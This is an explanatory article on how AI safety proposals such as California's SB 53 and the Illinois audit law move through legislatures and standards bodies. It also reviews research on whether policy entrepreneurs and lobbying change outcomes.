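# Who moves AI safety proposals into law and standards, and how they do it

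## How an AI safety proposal becomes a law or a standard

AI safety advocacy is the effort to turn ideas for preventing severe harm from artificial intelligence into rules for the companies that build it. A rule may be a statute, which a legislature passes; a regulation, which an agency writes under powers that a statute gives it; or a technical standard, which experts and national delegations negotiate in committee. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law or a contract obliges them to. Elected politicians and their staff, campaign groups, academic researchers, philanthropic funders and AI companies all take part in this work. Since 2023 they have argued over bills in several US states and in Congress, the European Union's AI Act and, with much less publicity, drafts in standards committees.

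### What the proposals ask for

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators usually set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trained it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

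The compute threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules for the think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that three models were trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably low because developers seldom publish their training compute, but they suggest how many more models a rule would cover if its threshold were cut from 10^26 to 10^25.

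The mildest duty in these bills is to publish a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 treats a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it, but SB 53 does not prescribe how safe a model must be. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or handling such risks.

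In a third-party audit, an organisation outside the company checks its compliance or its safety practice. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in 2026 in a law called SB 315. From 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the law and its internal controls. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note written before the bill was signed, adds that the auditor's fee may not depend on the result and that the developer must give the auditor access to the material it needs. Such an audit differs from a model evaluation, in which outsiders test what the model can do. Where a developer writes its own framework, a compliance auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed it, rather than whether the framework was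 good enough.

Other proposals would restrict development itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems that surpass human cognitive ability and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's general threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Caroli and Mehta observe that the most burdensome state bills have failed, while those close to existing company practice have become law. This pattern covers only a handful of bills and cannot by itself establish that the successful ones passed because they were modest.

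### An audit bill in a state legislature

Suppose a campaign group wants every large frontier developer to pay an outside auditor to check each year whether the company follows its own safety framework. The group takes its idea to California, whose procedure is broadly similar to other states'.

An outside group cannot introduce a bill in the California legislature. It needs a legislative author, the elected member who introduces the bill and manages it through the legislature. Capitol Weekly, a newspaper on state politics, reports that an outside "sponsor" usually suggests the legislation and a senator or Assembly member agrees to "author" it. (In Congress, the "sponsor" is the member who introduces the bill.) If no member agrees, the proposal does not become a bill. If one does, the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's law office, turns the proposal into statutory language in consultation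 with the author and sometimes the sponsor. The bill must then be public for 30 days before anyone may vote on it.

The Rules Committee assigns the bill to one or more policy committees, which hear the author, experts, lobbyists and members of the public. A majority of a policy committee can reject the bill, and a chair who dislikes one clause can refuse to support the bill unless it is removed. About 80 per cent of bills then go to a fiscal committee, according to Micheli (2024) in *CA Legislative Explainer*. Housing California's *Lifecycle of a Bill* explains that this committee may ask for amendments or hold the bill on the suspense file. The committee also sees agencies' estimates of their own costs, which gives officials an influence that outsiders easily overlook. For SB 53, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the state Department of Justice expected to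 need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and that it could not carry out the bill without new money.

If the full house passes the audit bill, the second house repeats the sequence. If the second house amends the bill, it returns to the first house for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or reject the changes. This vote can be contested. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, but approved the Assembly's amended version by 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If the first house rejects the changes, the bill can go to a conference committee of both houses. Such committees are rare in California, according to Micheli's *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2023).

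The governor generally has 12 days to sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and longer for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center describes overrides as extremely rare. The governor's objections therefore matter to legislators well before a bill reaches the governor.

The invented audit clause would most likely be removed at opponents' request from a bill that still passes, rather than meet one of these formal defeats. SB 53 once contained an audit duty that would have started in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the amended bill, lists the duty's removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". New York's legislators also removed a third-party audit duty from their frontier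 AI bill, while Illinois kept its own. A count of bills passed would treat all three states as successes, even though two of them dropped the duty.

Even after the audit law is signed, Congress could undo it through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them keep stricter rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November 2026 its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The invented audit duty would probably be preempted under the original bill, but it would survive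 under Trahan's later proposal if it were more protective than the federal rule.

### The same requirement in a standards body

A statute can require an audit without specifying what the auditor should measure. The Illinois law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which someone has to write for frontier AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a Washington panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and might draw on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks.

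The campaign group, or a company that wants a light audit, then turns to ISO. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and outsiders usually work through those bodies' national committees. For information technology, ISO has a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission, called ISO/IEC JTC 1. *ISO IEC Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) lists the stages in order in its table of contents: preliminary work, proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication.

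Somebody must first propose a new work item, in this example a standard for auditing safety frameworks. The proposal has to pass an acceptance test, such as showing that it answers a market need, as AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains. National members vote on the proposal and may reject it or return it for better definition. A working group of experts then writes the working draft. Consensus among the experts in the group is what counts at this stage, according to training slides by the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. Whoever writes the text decides a great deal, such as whether the auditor interviews staff or only reads documents. The parent committee next circulates a committee draft to its national members for comment. ISO's stage codes allow the committee to send that draft back to the working group or delete the project.

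The surviving draft goes to all national members for a ballot of about three months. Under ISO's published rules, approval requires a two-thirds majority of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If 30 participating members and ten other countries vote, at least 20 of the 30 must vote yes. The draft can still pass if the other ten participating members vote no, because ten is exactly a quarter of the 40 votes, but an eleventh negative vote from any country sends it back for further study. A member that votes no must give technical reasons, so delegations that arrive with replacement wording have an advantage. ISO publishes the standard after a final approval stage.

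No one can veto a standard the way a governor can veto a bill. An opponent has to persuade other delegations or weaken the text through successive comments. A published standard has legal force only when a contract or law refers to it, as EU law does with harmonised standards.

### The people in a campaign

State Senator Scott Wiener was the legislative author of SB 53. Its sponsoring organisations, the outside groups that help draft a bill and campaign for it, were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. California formally lists such groups as a bill's "source", which makes them easier to identify there than in most places.

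The technical drafter, who turns an aim into working definitions and thresholds, is harder to trace. The drafter may be a lawyer at the sponsoring organisation, an academic or a member of the author's staff. A validator is a respected expert, company, union or official whose public support makes a proposal easier for others to back. Sanders and Casar, for example, had endorsements from current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind when they presented their ban (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A broker connects groups that otherwise have little contact, for instance by introducing an AI researcher to a legislative aide who needs a definition quickly. Funders pay for the staff time this work requires and may never meet a legislator.

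Officials inside government write cost estimates, committee analyses and veto advice, and some do more to advance a proposal than any outside group could. Opponents range from those who want no bill at all to those who would accept a different one. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 listed two groups as opposed and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, as opposed unless amended, which is a starting position for negotiating changes to the bill.

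One person or company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic acted as a validator by supporting SB 53, which also regulates the company. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly backed California's earlier, stricter bill and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Political scientists use the term "policy entrepreneur" for anyone, in any of these roles, who spends their own time, money or reputation to get a particular change adopted.

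### What each kind of group may do

US federal law sorts advocacy groups by tax status and by how they take part in elections.

| Legal form | Lobbying on bills | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Limited; charities that choose a spending test have a sliding cap of at most $1 million a year | May not support or oppose candidates | May deduct gifts from taxable income; names usually stay private |
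| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | No cap, if the lobbying serves the group's purpose | May back candidates, if this is not its main activity | No charitable deduction; names usually stay private |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | As for a 501(c)(4) | As for a 501(c)(4) | Member companies pay dues |
| Political action committee (PAC) | Exists for elections | May give limited sums to candidates | At most $5,000 a year from each person; names public |
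| Super PAC | Exists for elections | Unlimited independent spending; may not give to candidates | No limit on gifts; names public |

Campaigners often pair a charity that publishes research with a 501(c)(4) organization that lobbies, and the two sometimes share staff. The tax rules on lobbying cover legislation, so a charity can comment on a draft regulation or send experts to a standards committee without using up its lobbying allowance. Private foundations face tighter limits and may not earmark grants for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that lobbies. These arrangements leave gaps in the public record of funding. A super PAC must name its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the record may not show that organization's own donors.

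### Changing an outcome or accompanying it

The Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. The bill still changed in the opponents' favour, losing its audit requirement while its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The same analysis reprints a letter in which supporters praise a power for the Attorney General that the latest amendments had already removed. A listing or a letter records a position on some version of a bill, but doesn't establish that the position influenced anyone.

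Even when a proposal becomes a law or standard, it is hard to tell whether the advocates, funders and companies that claim some credit changed the outcome. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. An advocate who then secures a law requiring such frameworks may have forced lasting change on reluctant companies, or may have helped write down what they were willing to accept anyway. To tell which happened, one needs a dated record of drafts, meetings and amendments, and some reason to think events would have gone differently without that advocate.

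## Theories of policy advocates and studies from other fields

Political scientists have argued for four decades about whether individual advocates change policy. Many start from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews about health and transport policy in the US federal government. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to business entrepreneurs because both invest their resources in the hope of a future return. The return may be material, such as a better job, or it may be the satisfaction of advancing a cause or belonging to a group.

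*Policy entrepreneurship in Asia*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, notes that Kingdon looked for policy entrepreneurs inside and outside government, in elected and appointed posts, interest groups and research organisations. A committee aide who gives up their evenings for a year to work on an audit clause would qualify. Scholars have not settled whether a lobbyist paid by a client to work on the same clause should also count.

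### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon thought that three processes, which he called streams, run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups propose and revise policies, often for years and before any politician wants them. Proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, shifts in public mood and the balance among organised interests.

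A policy window is a short period in which the three streams coincide. A change in the problem or politics stream usually opens it. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when the event that prompted it fades from attention, or when key people leave office. The entrepreneur tries to attach a proposal to the problem officials are worried about while the politics permit action.

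"Living" medical guidelines, which researchers update online as new evidence arrives, fit Kingdon's account well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* recounts that a researcher named Elliott and his colleagues proposed the idea in 2014. He then helped found an Australian collaboration that produced such guidelines for stroke and diabetes care. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the method already had a proof of concept and could expand quickly. Without this earlier work, though, someone else might have built a similar system under the pressure of the pandemic.

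According to Kingdon, the advocates most likely to succeed have a finished proposal before a policy window opens. They also have a claim to a hearing, through expertise, official position or the authority to speak for others, and they have political connections or negotiating skill. Kingdon particularly emphasized persistence, because advocates can seldom predict when a window will open. A capable advocate with a sound proposal may therefore fail for years and then succeed without having become more skilled.

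This account is hard to test because policy windows are much easier to identify in hindsight. i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* (2017) observes that windows are not clearly marked and that advocates need social acuity, the ability to read people and political situations, to notice them. If researchers infer that a window was open solely from the fact that a law passed, they cannot disprove the claim that laws pass when windows are open. A fair test would have to identify windows before the outcome is known and count those that closed without any action.

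Kingdon's streams may also affect which methods advocates choose. Frisch-Aviram, Beeri and Cohen, in *Entrepreneurship in the Policy Process*, compared published cases according to which stream dominated. Where politics or proposals dominated, entrepreneurs concentrated more on shaping and implementing policy than on defining the problem or evaluating results. The researchers were surprised to find no correlation between a dominant problem stream and the choice of strategy. Their comparison does not show whether the strategies worked.

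### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier offered a different explanation in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Their advocacy coalition framework covers a policy field over a decade or more. The actors are coalitions of legislators, officials, interest groups, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs about the field and coordinate their actions.

Sabatier sorted these beliefs by how firmly people hold them. People hardly ever give up general values, such as how far the state should interfere with business. They hold positions on the field as a whole less firmly, for example whether governments should restrict the development of frontier AI. They trade details of method most easily, such as the size of a fine or the frequency of an audit. Large policy changes usually need more than good arguments. A shock from outside the field, such as a change of government, may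 shift power between coalitions, or a visible failure inside the field may discredit the dominant one. Coalitions may also learn from evidence over many years, or negotiate because all of them find the existing situation intolerable.

An advocate's success depends heavily on their coalition's resources: its allies in office, money, public support and information. Skilled individuals can change details of policy in ordinary times, but they seldom reverse its main direction without a shock or a shift in power. The late changes to California's SB 53 could fit this pattern, since the opposing sides bargained over the audit duty and the maximum fine while the requirement to publish a safety framework survived. The theory does not prove this interpretation, and people disagree about whether an audit is a detail or a matter of principle.

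Kingdon and Sabatier differ over how replaceable an advocate is. Suppose the main promoter of an audit bill falls ill just as a policy window opens. Kingdon's account gives some reason to expect that the opportunity will be lost, because attaching a proposal to a problem takes a particular person's preparation and timing. Sabatier's account suggests that if a strong coalition backs the bill, another member will probably take over. Evidence that a campaign continued smoothly after its leader left would count against the leader's importance, but not the coalition's.

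Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory also includes policy brokers, who mediate between hostile coalitions. *Exceptional or just well connected?* (Christopoulos and Ingold, 2015) contrasts them with entrepreneurs. An entrepreneur wants the final policy to match a specific preference, while a broker looks for a compromise that keeps the field stable, for instance by giving a coalition reasons not to use its veto. This definition of a broker is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers anyone who connects groups that have little contact. Christopoulos and Ingold stress that broker and entrepreneur are roles people take in a particular process, and that one person may mix them. A legislative aide who arranges a meeting between AI companies and a campaign group could be seeking any workable deal or pushing the group's bill.

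### What 229 articles describe

Most research on policy entrepreneurs consists of case studies, and reviewers have tried to find what the cases have in common. *Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020) reviewed 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017. Environmental policy accounted for 55 of them and education for 31, but only seven concerned technology. About two-thirds dealt with national or transnational policy. The entrepreneurs came from the public sector in 114 articles, from non-profits in 21 and from private business in 15.

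The policy entrepreneurs in this literature include groups as well as the stereotypical lone champion. The reviewers found only individual entrepreneurs in 87 articles, only groups in 68 and both in 74, so groups played an entrepreneurial role in about 62 per cent of the articles.

The review names three traits (social acuity, persuasiveness and the ability to build trust) and 20 strategies. *Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* (Edri-Peer, Silveira and colleagues, 2023) applied the same list to 15 articles about front-line public workers, such as teachers, social workers and health professionals, who tried to change policy. The frequencies below cover only those 15 articles, not the wider set of 229.

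| Trait or strategy | Share of the 15 articles |
|---|---|
| Networking inside government | 100% |
| Seeking a solution to attach to the problem | 93% |
| Framing the problem | 86% |
| Networking outside government | 86% |
| Partnerships across organisations and sectors | 80% |
| Social acuity (trait) | 73% |
| Persuasiveness (trait) | 66% |
| Involving people who would benefit | 66% |
| Building and leading a team | 60% |
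| Taking personal risks | 53% |
| Using the media | 53% |
| Choosing the most favourable venue | 46% |
| Showing that the proposal can work in practice | 33% |
| Building trust (trait) | 26% |
| Political activation | 26% |
| Taking part in evaluation | One article |

The remaining strategies on the list are using symbols, planning the process, focusing on the core of a proposal, releasing information strategically, engaging citizens, working across institutional boundaries, and using "salami tactics" (dividing a large change into small steps).

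The figure of 86 per cent for framing means that most articles described someone framing a problem. It doesn't measure how much framing helped. The 100 per cent figure for networking inside government is unsurprising, because public employees could hardly avoid it. The figure for trust may be low because trust is harder to observe than a press campaign or a meeting, so researchers recorded it less often.

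Mintrom, who has studied policy entrepreneurs since the 1990s, lists ambition, social acuity, credibility, sociability and tenacity among their common attributes. *Policy entrepreneurship in Asia* points out that these qualities would help almost anyone get ahead in life. Researchers would have to compare successful advocates with unsuccessful ones who worked on similar proposals to learn whether these qualities help to change policy.

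### Comparing states and local advocates

Michael Mintrom's research on school choice came closer to such a comparison. School choice policies let parents pick among publicly funded schools, including charter schools, and US states considered them at different times. Mintrom asked education policy experts in the states to name the most important advocate, and identified policy entrepreneurs in 26 states. His 1997 article, *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*, therefore covered states with and without a policy entrepreneur.

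Mintrom used event history analysis to study legislative consideration of school choice and its adoption. For each year, this method takes the states that have not yet acted and estimates how their probability of acting varies with their circumstances, such as whether neighbouring states have acted. The presence and activity of an entrepreneur raised the estimated probability of both consideration and adoption.

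This is better evidence than a collection of success stories, because the data include states that did nothing, which could have contradicted the theory. But ambitious advocates may choose states where the legislature is already receptive, and experts may more easily remember an important advocate where a bill passed. Either would produce a correlation between entrepreneurs and adoption even if the entrepreneurs had changed little.

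Gwen Arnold moved the comparison from states to individuals in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (2020). She surveyed municipal clerks about the people most active in trying to pass local policies on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock. To enter the analysis, a person had to do at least one of ten things aimed at influencing policy. More than half spent a lot of time on advocacy, according to the clerks. Arnold then used statistical classification to find goals, characteristics and strategies that tended to occur together, and arrived at three types:

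- Highly engaged activists showed many entrepreneurial characteristics, used many strategies and pursued several policy goals.
- Advocates resembled activists but used fewer strategies and pursued fewer goals.
- Concerned citizens showed only a few of the features that scholars associate with entrepreneurs.

Arnold doubted whether concerned citizens should count as policy entrepreneurs, and found no agreed rule for this in earlier research. She also compared the types with the clerks' ratings of each person's success. The clerks were not part of the campaigns, so they had less reason to boast, but they could describe only what they had seen or heard about. A clerk who knew that someone had won might also have remembered that person as more energetic and better connected.

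Researchers later surveyed advocates directly in Pennsylvania. They collected 3,746 local newspaper articles about gas drilling and traced people and organisations that the articles mentioned. They emailed 1,133 people, plus a few whom others had recommended, and 121 answered. Of these, 37 met the researchers' tests for a policy entrepreneur, which covered their effort, their goals, their strategies or characteristics, and whether they worked with anyone else, but did not require them to have succeeded.

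These 37 people rated their success in getting officials to adopt policies between 2 and 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who built teams, used people skills or drew ideas from varied sources reported more success in getting officials' attention. The researchers reported no such pattern for getting policies adopted. Most of the other features they tested, including the number of strategies a person used, had no clear relation to any kind of success.

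A sample of 37 can easily miss moderate effects, and with so many comparisons a few would look significant by chance. The respondents also rated themselves. The gap between winning attention and winning a policy is still worth taking seriously, because an AI safety group can report many meetings and invitations to testify without having changed the text of any policy.

### Network position

Many accounts of effective advocates stress that they know the right people. Network analysis makes this claim measurable by drawing each person as a point and each relationship as a line. One common measure, betweenness centrality, counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. For a person *v*, it is

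**C(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ**

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between two other people *s* and *t*, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through *v*. The sum runs over every pair of other people, counting each pair once. If two people have two equally short paths between them and only one passes through *v*, that pair adds a half.

Suppose that A, B and C are AI researchers who all know one another, and that D, E and F are legislative staff who all know one another. The only link between the two groups is X, who knows A and D. A message from B to E must pass through A, X and D. There are nine pairs of one researcher and one staff member, and the shortest path between each pair runs through X, so X scores 9.

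Now B meets E at a conference and they stay in touch. The shortest path from A to D still runs through X, which adds 1 to X's score. A can reach F through X and D or through B and E, and both routes have three steps, so they add a half. C and D also have two equally short routes, one of them through X, and add another half. The other six pairs have shorter routes that avoid X, so X's score falls from 9 to 2.

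| Person | Score before B meets E | Score after B meets E |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 |
| A and D, each | 8 | 2.5 |
| B and E, each | 0 | 4 |
| C and F, each | 0 | 0 |

By meeting each other, B and E have become the best-placed people in the network. X has lost most of the advantage, despite keeping every contact and being just as able as before. If B and E had met shortly before a vote, a researcher relying on a network drawn a month earlier would have interviewed the wrong person.

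Someone with high betweenness could pass on, delay or reshape information, but may not have done so. Christopoulos and Ingold use the measure only as a filter, because brokers and entrepreneurs can both score highly. Next, they look at what kinds of contacts each person has. They expect entrepreneurs to have ties to powerful people and to gain from contacts who do not know one another. They expect brokers to be more likely to link weakly connected people and to act as trusted intermediaries between people with no direct tie.

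Christopoulos and Ingold applied these measures to Swiss climate policy and to EU competition and transport policy. They started from extraordinary policy outcomes, then examined the people involved, so their cases cannot show how many equally well-placed people achieved nothing. They also set aside the question of whether a central position gives people power or reflects the power they already have. For example, a committee chair whom everyone calls will look central in any network, mainly because the chair has authority over bills.

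### Successes, hindsight and missing entrepreneurs

Researchers most often identify policy entrepreneurs by starting from a successful policy and asking who was behind it. This can mislead them because it leaves out failed campaigns. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 20 succeed and 80 fail. Determined leaders run 18 of the successful campaigns and 72 of the failed ones. A researcher who studies only the successes will find that 90 per cent had determined leaders and may conclude that determination matters. But 90 per cent of the failures also had determined leaders, so determination made no difference in this example.

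This kind of selection also favours prominent people. When researchers ask officials to name influential advocates, the officials tend to name people they already know. They may never mention someone who worked through a local group or supplied the wording that a better-known ally later presented.

Hindsight affects how researchers describe the people they do find. The same stubbornness can look like persistence in an advocate who wins and like an inability to compromise in one who loses. Some studies also identify policy entrepreneurs partly by their influence, which makes it circular to report that entrepreneurs influence policy.

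Cases that don't fit the expected pattern are especially useful here. Smith (2010) compared four US states that considered changing which degree nurses must hold. The three campaigns with a policy entrepreneur behind them all failed, and the only one that succeeded had none. Botterill (2013) found that several efforts by policy entrepreneurs to create a national drought programme failed in the United States, while Australia adopted one without a policy entrepreneur. Munira and Fritzen (2007) found that Thailand's government adopted a new vaccine programme with no clear entrepreneur behind it.

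An entrepreneur is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to pass. In contrast to the nursing and drought cases, Crow's 2010 research in Colorado found that entrepreneurs were active in the communities that sought a new kind of water right and absent from those that did not. Together with Mintrom's results, this suggests that entrepreneurs may still raise the chances of adoption in some fields, by an amount that probably varies with local politics. In cases such as Thailand's, researchers may also have missed an entrepreneur who worked quietly inside a ministry and left no trace.

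### Process tracing

*Policy entrepreneurship in Asia* recommends asking how the existing situation might have changed without a policy entrepreneur. Field experiments can answer a version of this question by randomly assigning contacts with legislators, but nobody can rerun the passage of a whole law. The main alternative is process tracing, in which a researcher sets out the steps by which an advocate might have changed the result, does the same for rival explanations, and checks each explanation against dated records.

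A campaign group might send its wording for an audit clause to a legislator's office, where an aide passes it to the drafters. The clause then appears in the next version of the bill, and the legislator keeps it when companies object. Rival explanations might be that the drafters copied another state's law, that a committee chair demanded the clause, or that the largest companies had already agreed to it.

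Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that a claim must pass to stay in contention. One such test of the claim that a group put a clause into a bill is whether the group contacted the legislator's office before the clause appeared. If it did not, the claim is false. If it did, the claim survives but is not proven, because many other people may have contacted the office in the same week. "Smoking gun" evidence would strongly support the claim, but failing to find it would weaken the claim only slightly. An example is an email in which an aide tells the drafters to use the group's wording, which may not exist even if the claim is true because aides often give instructions by telephone.

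Evidence should move one's confidence according to how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Bayesian terms:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the advocate mattered) / P(evidence if not)**

Suppose a researcher begins with a 20 per cent probability that the group's memo produced the clause, which is odds of 1 to 4. The researcher then finds that the clause contains an unusual definition that also appears in the memo, and estimates that this match had a 60 per cent chance if the memo was the source and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The match is 12 times as likely if the memo was the source, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75 per cent.

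Then the researcher finds the same definition in an older think-tank paper that the drafters had on file. A match now looks much more likely even if the memo had no influence, perhaps 50 per cent. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability ends at about 23 per cent, barely above where it began. These numbers are guesses, but they are useful mainly because choosing them makes the researcher estimate how likely the evidence would be under the rival explanation.

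Confidence that an advocate influenced an AI policy measure should rise if officials with no reason to be generous give the advocate credit, if opponents describe the advocate as the obstacle in private messages, or if a legislator's recorded position changes soon after a meeting with the advocate and no other event explains the change. It should fall if officials had already planned the measure, if companies had already accepted it, or if a similar legislature adopted the same rule without a comparable campaign. An advocate may have written a clause without affecting whether the bill passed, or won the votes for a bill that others wrote, so claims about drafting and passage need separate evidence.

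Process tracing has its own selection problem when researchers apply it only to famous victories. They need to trace failed campaigns with equal care, including those run by advocates whom colleagues considered highly skilled. Even then, the method can show what happened in particular cases but not how much a trait helps on average. It also depends on which records survive. If the only evidence is the advocate's own recollection, it should hardly change our confidence that the advocate made a difference, because people who believe in their work tend to remember having mattered whether or not they did.

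## Experiments and surveys on what moves legislators

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign which legislators an advocate contacts and what message each receives. Apart from chance differences, the groups should be alike in party, seniority and prior interest, so a difference in what they do afterwards is evidence that the contact mattered, and this evidence doesn't depend on the advocate's memory. However, researchers can randomise only small, repeatable acts such as an email or a briefing, which are a minor part of what a sponsoring organisation does for a bill.

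### Stories and facts about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, almost every one in the country. Each office received one of six emails, which paired one of three kinds of content with one of two ways of framing AI. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet or, as a control, basic background on the think tank. The framing stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

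The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical framing did as well as the competitive one, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on the share of offices that engaged with the control email, which neither the article's abstract nor the researchers' summary gives. If a third of the offices, about 2,430, received stories and 3 per cent of control offices engaged, a 34 per cent rise would bring the share to about 4 per cent, or about 25 additional offices nationwide. If 15 per cent of control offices engaged, the same rise would bring it to about 20 per cent, or about 124 additional offices.

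In their summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but they did not measure anyone's opinion. A legislator may click on a link to find arguments against what it says, and the person who clicks may be an aide. Attending a webinar takes more effort than clicking, but a legislator who attends may still not vote for a bill.

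Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves advocates with a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need information are often the least able to take it in.

Attention can even rise while agreement falls. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An AI safety campaign that chose its stories by counting clicks would miss such an effect.

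Brennen (2025) reports in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use. Few advocates of rules on catastrophic AI risk can tell a comparable story, because the harm they hope to prevent has not happened.

### A lobbyist and a staffer with the same facts

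Few experiments measure more than clicks. Scott (2023) notes that very few earlier experiments had tested whether sending research to policymakers changes their use of it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, came closer to measuring a decision. They worked with three lobbyists who randomly chose which legislators received information about real proposals, and then recorded which legislators publicly supported those proposals.

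Support meant cosponsorship (adding one's name to a colleague's bill) in the experiment on veterans' bills, and posting a message of support on Twitter in the three experiments on higher education.

| Experiment | Legislators and proposals | What the lobbyist provided | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 members, 16 veterans' bills | Face-to-face briefing by a citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
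| Northern state, 2016 | 210 members, two budget items | Research sheet emailed by a college's lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Northern state, 2017 | 206 members, same two items | Same approach, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Northern state, 2018 | 196 members, student aid | Email from the head of a college trade association | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, but the experiments rule out large effects better than small ones. In the 2016 college experiment, 2.9 per cent represents six expressions of support, compared with three among the legislators who received the research sheet. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) runs from about −4 to +1 percentage points. Schiff and Schiff found a relative rise of 34 per cent for stories. On such a low base, a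 rise of that size would be only one percentage point, so this experiment could not rule it out.

In the 2016 and 2017 college experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to post a message, including those who did not get the research sheet. These experiments tested what a page of research adds to a request, not the effect of the request itself. The researchers left out party leaders, because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them, and the 2018 experiment excluded key committee leaders as well. These exclusions avoided skewing the comparison but removed the people with the most power over a bill.

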